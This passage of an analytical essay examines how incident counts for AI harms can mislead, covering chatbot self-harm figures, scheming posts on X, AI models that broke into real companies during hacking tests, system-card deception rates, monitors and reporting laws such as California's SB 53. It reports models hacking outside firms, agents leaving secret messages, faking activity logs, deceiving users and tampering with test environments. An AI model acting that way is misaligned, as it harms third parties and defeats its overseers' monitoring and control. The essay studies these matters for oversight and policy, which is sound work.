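Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the paper classifies the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 59%. Yet the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures on its models' responses. The user numbers and the 0.15% appear in both harm and exposure, so they largely cancel when the paper divides one by the other. If the researchers had kept the harmful share at 60% throughout, they would have estimated 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 and no improvement. User numbers affect the result only by giving more weight to busier months. The twelve monthly shares for 2025 average 40%, but weighting them by users lowers the average to 33% because many more people were using chatbots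 by the end of the year.

The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but an error in the 0.15% would change both by the same proportion. That would leave the harmful share unchanged, while an error in the response figures would change it. The 59% is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that chatbots became safer.

The response figures are also a weak basis for counting harm. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In automated grading, the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the earlier version. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad answers and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Applying such rates to every relevant conversation probably makes both yearly totals much too high.

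OpenAI's other figures support part of the paper's trend, even if its totals are wrong. OpenAI estimates that bad responses about self-harm fell by 65% in actual use after the new safeguards and model, close to the 60% fall that the paper assumes between September and October (from 20% to 8%). The larger improvement over the older GPT-4o is less certain. The paper's shares imply that the new GPT-5 gave 87% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer. If the clinicians' figure is right and the first GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o, the harmful share fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, rather than by 44%.

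None of these figures is a fully independent measure of OpenAI's policy. The company wrote the definitions of a good response, then used them both to train the model and to grade it. The clinicians provide some outside judgment, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Comparing whole years also hides when harm rose and fell. Under the paper's assumptions, harmful conversations numbered about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The yearly totals show harm rising by two-thirds, although the weekly figure ended slightly below where it started. The paper acknowledges that its method represents a spike and reversal as a steady change, and that available data rarely match the dates of a policy. Evaluating OpenAI's changes in August and October would require at least monthly figures.

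### When biases don't cancel

The paper argues that, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol", trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when one period is compared with another. A safety policy that changes how incidents are detected or reported breaks this assumption.

Their own inputs may not meet the condition. They apply the 0.15% share that OpenAI published in October 2025 to every month since January 2024. If the share was 0.10% in 2024, relevant conversations grew 4.5-fold, not threefold. OpenAI also warns that its measuring tools will change and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones.

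A change in measurement can distort estimates of exposure as well as harm. Suppose OpenAI begins to count vaguer signs of distress, and this adds 12 million milder conversations to the 12 million in 2025. If 5% of the additional conversations go badly, the number of harmful conversations rises from 4 million to 4.6 million, but their share of the total drops from 33% to 19%. The method would show a large improvement even if the chatbot answered every user as before.

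The paper's study of self-driving cars has firmer data, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated distance grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 distance depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator, which the researchers estimate at between 49% and 68%. Across that range, the 2025 rate is between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. However, a large enough change in which crashes companies had to report, or in how fully they complied, could account for the fall.

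### Misbehaviour reported on X

News stories are a particularly poor source for incidents that are technical and hurt nobody, such as an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such incidents in screenshots and chat logs posted on X. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the AI's users or developers. They also count related behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop.

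The researchers collected nearly 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored these from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

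They found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To see whether growing attention explained this, they compared it with two other trends:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

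Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives a 2.9-fold rise in incidents per screened post, so a general increase in complaints about AI is unlikely to explain the whole trend. But the adjustment doesn't measure the chance that someone who sees an agent misbehave will post convincing evidence of it. That chance could grow much faster than the number of complaints, for instance if programmers learned from a few viral cases to share their screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may have become more likely to report high-quality evidence.

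This concern is greater because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If users began to include slightly more of the conversation in their screenshots, many posts that would have scored 4 could score 5 without any change in what the agents did.

The researchers also had no figure for how much people were using AI agents. Several new models and tools for agents came out during those months, including the popular OpenClaw, so people were probably giving agents more work. If agent use doubled and the share of incidents that people posted grew 2.45-fold, recorded incidents would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the agents' tendency to misbehave. The increase was highly statistically significant, which rules out chance but not heavier use or more frequent posting.

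The study scores posts from every month with the same model and rules, which avoids one common source of error. In a test on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two expert reviewers agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.77 versus 0.70). Doubts remain about the data. Some screenshots may be fake, X users are disproportionately technical, and many programmers can't share their employers' data. It is also hard to tell a scheming agent from one that misunderstood its instructions.

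### Which policy questions can these data answer?

Public records can show that a type of harm occurs outside the laboratory. For instance, before a regulator requires safeguards against agents that override a user's instruction to stop, it needs credible examples more than a precise rate. The AI Incident Database was built for this purpose, with the stated aim of learning from experience to prevent further harm. A database can also give a lower bound on the number of incidents, if someone first removes duplicates and general articles.

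The records can also show which harms are gaining public attention. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. This could help a regulator decide what to investigate, though deepfakes may be easier to notice and report than a biased credit score.

Public incident databases are much less useful for judging one developer's policy. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. When scammers use a fake video on Facebook, news stories name Facebook's owner, Meta, but often not the tool that made the video. A developer could therefore stop its tool from producing such videos without visibly changing the database, especially if the scammers switched to another tool.

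The counts for a single product are also small. Suppose a chatbot appears in 12 entries in the year before a policy and 6 in the year after. Even if news coverage and editing stayed constant, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from an 81% fall to a 33% rise. The much larger OECD monitor would help only if its additional entries were separate incidents, and in the self-harm search most of them were not.

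*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends measuring very common or mostly private harms with surveys and with data from the companies that run the systems. The surveys could work like the victim surveys used for crime. Company data can cover far more conversations than a survey, but the companies that supply it also decide how to monitor their systems.

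## What do AI developers' own figures show when their monitoring changes?

AI developers keep records of what their models do in tests and in conversations with users, so they can count incidents that never reach the news. They publish some of these counts, such as how many accounts they have banned or how often a new model deceived its testers. Like police and hospital figures, these counts can rise or fall because of changes in detection, the recording rule or exposure.

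### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during security tests.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had entered its systems. Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI set off an investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own models, which had been looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its old test runs on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three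 incidents. On 27 July it told Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after the testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed three break-ins that the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported. An Irregular spokesperson said that the relevant labs had known since late July, as quoted in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

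| Incidents | When they happened (2026) | When they became public |
|---|---|---|
| One, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | September |
| Three, by other Claude models (Anthropic) | April or later | 30 July |
| Three, by Gemini (Google) | May | 18 September |
| One, at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 16 to 21 July |
| One, by a Meta model | By early August | 5 August |

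All nine cases became public within about nine weeks, although the first happened in January. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the most recent but became public first. Meta's case was the third announcement in recent weeks that a model had improperly accessed an outside company. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described it as the third time this had happened in recent weeks, but Anthropic's earliest case then known dated from April.

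OpenAI's disclosure clearly led Anthropic to search. It probably also led to Google's discovery, since the labs learned of the problem within days of Anthropic contacting Irregular. Without the Hugging Face attack, which the victim noticed, the other break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

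Break-ins may still have become more common in 2026. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, and its earliest known incident dates from January 2026, when its models were more capable. But it had also added more and harder tests over that time, which created more opportunities for break-ins. Telling these explanations apart would require the monthly number of runs in which a model was trying to hack something and could reach the internet.

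At OpenAI, the delay came partly from people not recognizing the significance of what they had found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A log that records an event only once someone understands it would date this one to July, but better communication between teams could have moved that date to May.

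### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident in the missed transcripts. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes a much wider search. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

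The result is reassuring, but less so than the number of transcripts suggests, because the search's sensitivity was tested on only four known incidents. It found all four, but a search that caught just half of such incidents would still do so one time in 16 (0.5⁴ ≈ 6%). Anthropic also designed the search after studying those incidents, so it may be better at finding similar ones than at finding other kinds of break-ins.

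The incident rate also depends heavily on how exposure is measured. The first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The wider search brought the total to seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, although the models were no safer, because many of the extra transcripts came from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, where a model had little reason to attack anyone.

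Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That is consistent with Anthropic's first figure, but readers can't calculate the number of incidents without knowing how many simulations Irregular ran. Irregular typically runs thousands for a single release. If it had run 200,000 in total, the rate would mean fewer than 20 incidents.

A developer can also reduce break-ins without changing its models. The Claude models in these tests had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened had the tests been properly isolated. If it now isolates them, break-ins of this kind should become rarer. That would reduce harm and be evidence for better isolation, but it would not show whether Anthropic's training had made Claude more careful.

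### How many incidents, and of what kind?

Irregular argued that the disclosures after Anthropic's were "not materially separate incidents", because they had the same underlying cause. In one exercise, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website, and several models attacked the real site. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected Irregular's argument in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

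An engineer can count causes to learn how many faults to fix, while someone interested in harm should count victims. Anthropic uses a third rule and counts four runs that attacked the same company as one incident, so its total of four incidents covers seven runs. In another of the four, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, which also counts as one incident. A developer could change its total severalfold by switching between these ways of counting.

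Developers can also reclassify incidents. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September it decided that Claude's behaviour had been misaligned. A chart of misalignment incidents based on Anthropic's reports would therefore have gained three cases in September, even though the incidents had happened months earlier.

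Anthropic had better evidence the second time because its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing what the model could see, and watched what they did next. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack in the original run after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

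Google, by contrast, said that its three break-ins were not misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google noted that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. The distinction may be fair, since one of the Claude models never stopped. But Anthropic's reruns show that a model can stop once by luck, and Anthropic found fault even with the model that had stopped. A table of misalignment incidents by company would list at least three for Anthropic and none for Google, partly because the two companies apply different standards for what counts as misalignment.

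### When companies start to publish sooner

OpenAI's new disclosure policy of September 2026 changed both which cases become public and how quickly. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, can take longer. One of the first six reports was about models that had uploaded files to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026.

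Shortening the delay before publication temporarily raises the number of published cases, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a developer finds two cases a month and publishes each one six months later. If it switches to publishing immediately, it releases that month's two cases along with the 12 still waiting. The published count jumps from two to 14, then falls back to two the next month. Someone who used the month of the switch as the baseline could credit the next safety measure with the 86% drop. Sorting cases by the date they happened removes the surge, if the developer gives that date.

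In 2026 OpenAI also widened its internal monitoring of its models. Its later counts of misbehaviour will therefore reflect a closer search as well as a faster procedure, and neither the September reports nor anything published earlier is a clean baseline for a trend. Anthropic has also said it will begin to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, using set criteria.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

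American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on which companies search and where. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

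Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train AI models. Amazon compared the data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so the matches were copies of existing images. They were evidence of what circulates on the web and how thoroughly Amazon had checked, but not that people were using AI to make more abuse images. NCMEC said it could do little with the reports because Amazon had not said where the images came from.

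The size of the increase without Amazon depends on its exact share of the reports. If Amazon sent 90% of a million reports, the other companies sent 100,000, about one and a half times the 2024 total. If it sent 80%, they sent 200,000, about three times the 2024 total. Both calculations assume that few of the 2024 reports came from Amazon. Either result would be a serious rise, but much smaller than the fifteenfold increase in total reports.

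OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose almost as sharply, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to figures WIRED published in December 2025.

| OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 79-fold |
| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23-fold |
| Pieces of content per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | |

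The number of reports grew more than three times as fast as the amount of content, because a typical report covered several files in 2024 but only one in 2025. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, so content reported per user would have risen nearly sixfold. OpenAI attributed the overall increase to new features that let people upload images, to the growing number of users and to its investment in reviewing more material. The new features could raise the amount of abuse material per user, while reviewing more material raises only the share that OpenAI finds. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed to the rise per user.

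A change in recording rules can also lower NCMEC's figures. Its total for all kinds of online abuse fell 43%, from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC had started letting companies combine many reports about one viral image into a single report. When it counted the underlying incidents separately, the 2024 figure was 29.2 million, a fall of 19%. Even that fall may not reflect less abuse, because more messages are now end-to-end encrypted, so the companies carrying them cannot scan their contents.

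### Banned accounts

Counts of banned accounts can also depend on how many cases a company has time to investigate. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including some behind scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda. Each network can take investigators weeks to trace because they have to connect accounts set up to look unrelated.

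Suppose that 200 such networks use a chatbot and that the company's investigators can complete 40 cases a year. If a new safeguard drives away half of the networks, the remaining 100 are still more than the investigators can handle, so the company will again report 40. The share it catches will have doubled from 20% to 40%, so the count doesn't show the fall in misuse. If the company instead hires twice as many investigators and the safeguard does nothing, the count will double to 80.

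Automated bans don't have this limit, but their number depends on the detector's threshold. If a company lowers the threshold, it will ban more malicious users and more innocent ones. Successful appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken, but they undercount them because some people who lose an account open another or go to a competitor instead of appealing. Appeals also don't show how many malicious users the detector missed.

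The rules on who may have an account also change. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by firms in countries where it does not offer its services, such as China. An account could then break the rules even if its owner used Claude as before. Bans for this reason should be counted separately from bans for fraud or hacking, or the total will appear to show growing misuse.

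One person can also account for many bans. A scammer who loses an account may open ten more, and if the company closes them all, it will record 11 bans. Faster detection could therefore increase the number of bans while reducing what the scammer does with each account. The company could show whether this was happening by publishing how long malicious accounts stayed open and how much they used the model. These figures would still leave out the accounts it never found.

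### Deception rates in system cards

Most developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. These figures avoid some of the problems above because the developer decides how many tests to run and can give two models the same tests. In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported how often the model deceived users, for instance by claiming to have done something it had not. On conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, a monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5, a fall of 56%.

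The same monitor checked both models, but it may not have been equally accurate on both. If it caught 80% of o3's deceptive responses and only 35% of GPT-5's, the two models were equally deceptive. The drop in deception could also be larger than reported. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1.5% of all responses from each model, it correctly flagged 3.3% of o3's responses and 0.6% of GPT-5's, and deception fell by 82%. As in Fiedler's comparison of two models, correcting for detector error would require separate error rates for each model.

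The choice of test matters at least as much. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether the model would answer anyway. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, a fall of 90%. Both results can be right, but a developer that wanted to advertise its progress could choose the larger one, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know how rare deception was in ordinary use.

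Tests also change when models fail in ways that nobody had anticipated. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as serious as that in the break-ins, so it added a test that imitates the break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured, and the company wrote new ones. If a system card reports an overall rate of bad behaviour, adding harder tests can raise that rate even if the new model is safer than the last.

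Developers can avoid such a break by running the new test on old models, much as hospital reviewers can reread old records. Anthropic did this with its test imitating the Mythos 5 break-in. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three models took the same test, so a change in the test can't explain the difference.

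The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic built the test around a situation in which Mythos 5 had already failed, so that model was likely to do badly. Campbell saw the same problem in Connecticut, where the crackdown followed an exceptionally bad year. The newer models might look better here than they would in a situation chosen differently. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

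Anthropic also measured biased reasoning in the models it has released since the Claude 4 series, using a new test that had played no part in training them. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence so as to justify what the model is doing. The rate generally fell over time and was lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But on Anthropic's tests of the behaviour behind the break-ins, Mythos 5 did unusually badly for a model released when it was. A comparison of only Mythos 5 and its successor would therefore show a larger improvement than the longer trend supports.

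OpenAI applied the same principle within a single training run. After the Hugging Face attack, its researchers improved a monitor so that it better recognised the kinds of behaviour involved, then used it to review records from training. They found that attempts to tamper with the testing environment became more frequent over the course of one run. Because they used the same improved monitor on the early and late parts of the run, the change in monitoring can't have caused the rise.

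Anthropic also tested some of its new monitors on the break-ins. The monitors caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, but there were too few cases to give more than a rough idea of their sensitivity.

### Who can check the figures?

Developers have a good argument for counting incidents themselves. Nobody else holds the transcripts, and in Anthropic's case the companies attacked could not have reported break-ins they had not noticed. Some failures also appear only when many people use a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. An outsider with a fixed list of tests would miss these. Developers can also have good reason not to publish everything, as when Anthropic withheld most of its break-in transcripts to protect the companies affected.

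Critics answer that a company with sole access to the data can also choose what to count and when to announce it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to say much more about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published a full technical report a month later. Others have disclosed less. Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them, at least seven weeks after the labs had learned of the problem. In August, ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not released a full incident report. Woodward complained that Irregular's account contained nothing an outside reader could prove false.

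The record can also omit incidents the company knows about. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could find it because the agents had left traces on a public site, but most incidents inside a company's systems leave no public traces.

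Companies can also let outsiders investigate. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published their own report. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from before and after its break-ins, and to let employees share confidential information with it. This wider access matters because investigators who see only the incidents a company has already found can check how it described them but not how many it missed. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR can continue only if Anthropic agrees.

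## What will incident-reporting laws add to the record?

METR can see Anthropic's records only as long as Anthropic agrees. A reporting law can compel a developer to disclose an incident, if the law covers that kind of incident and the developer obeys. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California's SB 53 inspired the other two laws.

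The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of "serious incidents", in this case to national regulators. The Act's definition includes violations of rights as well as safety incidents, while New York's bill, as it stood in 2025, covered only safety (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). An AI system that unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their race could therefore add to a European count but not to New York's.

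### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

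1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
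3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

Only deception is reportable before anyone suffers harm. The law's chapter on whistleblowers uses the term "critical safety incident" more broadly. There, it covers the theft of a model's weights even if the theft leads only to property damage and the model is below the computing threshold. Two people could therefore correctly count different numbers of critical safety incidents under the same statute.

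The computing threshold can also change the number of reported incidents. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, incidents involving those models will no longer be reportable, even though the models are no safer. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

### The break-in that fell below the threshold

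An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in injured nobody, and any damage presumably fell far short of $1 billion.

The reason the deception clause didn't apply is less clear. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This happened during a test of hacking ability that wasn't designed to elicit deception. The answer may depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed that catastrophic risk had "materially increased", a phrase the law doesn't define. The developer has to judge this first, because the state may not hear of the incident unless the developer reports it. A company that reads the phrase broadly will report more incidents than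 one that reads it narrowly, even if their models behave identically. State officials could also change their interpretation, which would create a break in the series even if the law stayed the same.

Which incidents a law requires to be reported can stay unclear for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

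Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would also have required annual third-party audits, and the auditors might have noticed incidents that a company failed to report. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but this incident involved models escaping their developer's control, which the law lists among the dangers of advanced AI.

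OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November, Newsom's office recommended wider incident reporting, along with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

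### The first official figures

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports listed none as filed (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so readers probably won't be able to compare developers or link a change in incidents to one company's safety policy.

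The first report may list no incidents. Even if every developer complied, an empty report would be weak evidence of safety. If California averaged three reportable incidents a year, about 5% of years would still have none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Compliance is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

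Report counts from before and after each law's start date are not comparable, because companies had no duty to report before it. The figures can remain misleading for some time afterwards, because developers often discover incidents late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Suppose ten reportable incidents occur every year, and developers discover half of them in the same year and half in the next. If a new law covers only incidents that occur after it starts, companies will report five in its first year and ten in its second, even though the number of incidents has not changed.

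The office's annual report covers the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report, whenever they happened. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. If it hires more staff and works through a backlog of public reports, the number of incidents in the annual report may rise for that reason alone.

Incidents could also disappear from California's figures. SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that switched could therefore stop filing with the state, and the state's count would fall even if the developer's models hadn't changed.

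### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

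This definition would produce a very different record from SB 53's:

| Event | Must the developer report it under SB 53? | Under the federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Probably a control incident |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications to a real government website instead of a practice copy | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
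| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent delete files | Only if the harm is severe enough | Not a control incident |
| A safeguard stops an agent just before it escapes from a test | Probably not | A near miss |

GovAI favours mandatory reporting of near misses and also wants the laws to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are useful partly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

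Larger counts make a change easier to detect. If harmful incidents fall from two a year to one, chance could easily be the reason. If near misses are 300 times as common and fall by 20%, from 600 to 480, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 10% to 29%. This calculation assumes that near misses are independent and that companies report the same share of them in both years. The second assumption is hard to defend, because a company can more easily overlook an event that did no damage.

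Near misses can rise when safety improves and fall when it worsens. Suppose agents try to leave a test environment 100 times a year and succeed 20 times, leaving 80 near misses. If better containment stops all but five of the next 100 attempts, successful escapes fall by 75% while near misses rise by 19%, from 80 to 95. Someone who saw only the near misses would think safety had worsened. A reporting system therefore needs to publish the two figures separately.

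A threshold can also be too low, and Wei and Heim warn that a reporting system can fill with reports of little use. Near misses are especially hard to define because people can disagree about whether a risk was foreseeable. A narrow threshold based on deaths gives a more consistent count, but it may yield too few cases to evaluate anything.

### When lawmakers change the definition

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, advises lawmakers to adapt their thresholds as technology changes, and even to replace the measures behind those thresholds. This makes sense for regulating a fast-moving industry, but each revision makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

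Suppose California receives two incident reports in one year under its current definition, then widens the definition and receives 40 the next. If the state also publishes how many of the 40 would have met the old definition, readers can compare the two years by the same standard. But if only one would have met it, readers can learn almost nothing from the fall from two to one.

Applying the new definition to the earlier year would be more informative. Developers could search their stored transcripts for incidents that were not reportable at the time. If they found 58 besides the two already reported, the comparable count would have fallen by a third, from 60 to 40. The search would have to be as thorough as the later year's monitoring. Developers could not do the search if they had deleted the transcripts, so GovAI's recommendation that laws specify which data developers must preserve would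 help evaluators as well as investigators.

### What the form asks

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies, and to ask whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to ask when or how the developer discovered the incident. Those two facts would let an analyst see whether reports rose after a developer introduced a new monitor. The law only sets out what the form must include, so the state could probably add these questions without new legislation.

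The form also lacks any measure of exposure, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports. If the state required exposure figures only with incident reports, companies with no incidents would never supply them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and lawmakers could ask for exposure figures on the same schedule. The state can also easily notice when a quarterly summary is missing, but it may never learn that an incident report is.

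Reports from other people can reveal some of the missing incidents. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration received reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplemented the agency's main source of reports. California also accepts reports from the public, but it may receive few from users. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency.

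One incident may also lead to reports in California, New York and Europe. Adding the three jurisdictions' totals would count it three times unless the authorities shared a reference number. Reporting is simpler for events such as oil spills and railway accidents in the United States, where the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes the report and forwards it to the relevant agencies.

### Who can read the reports?

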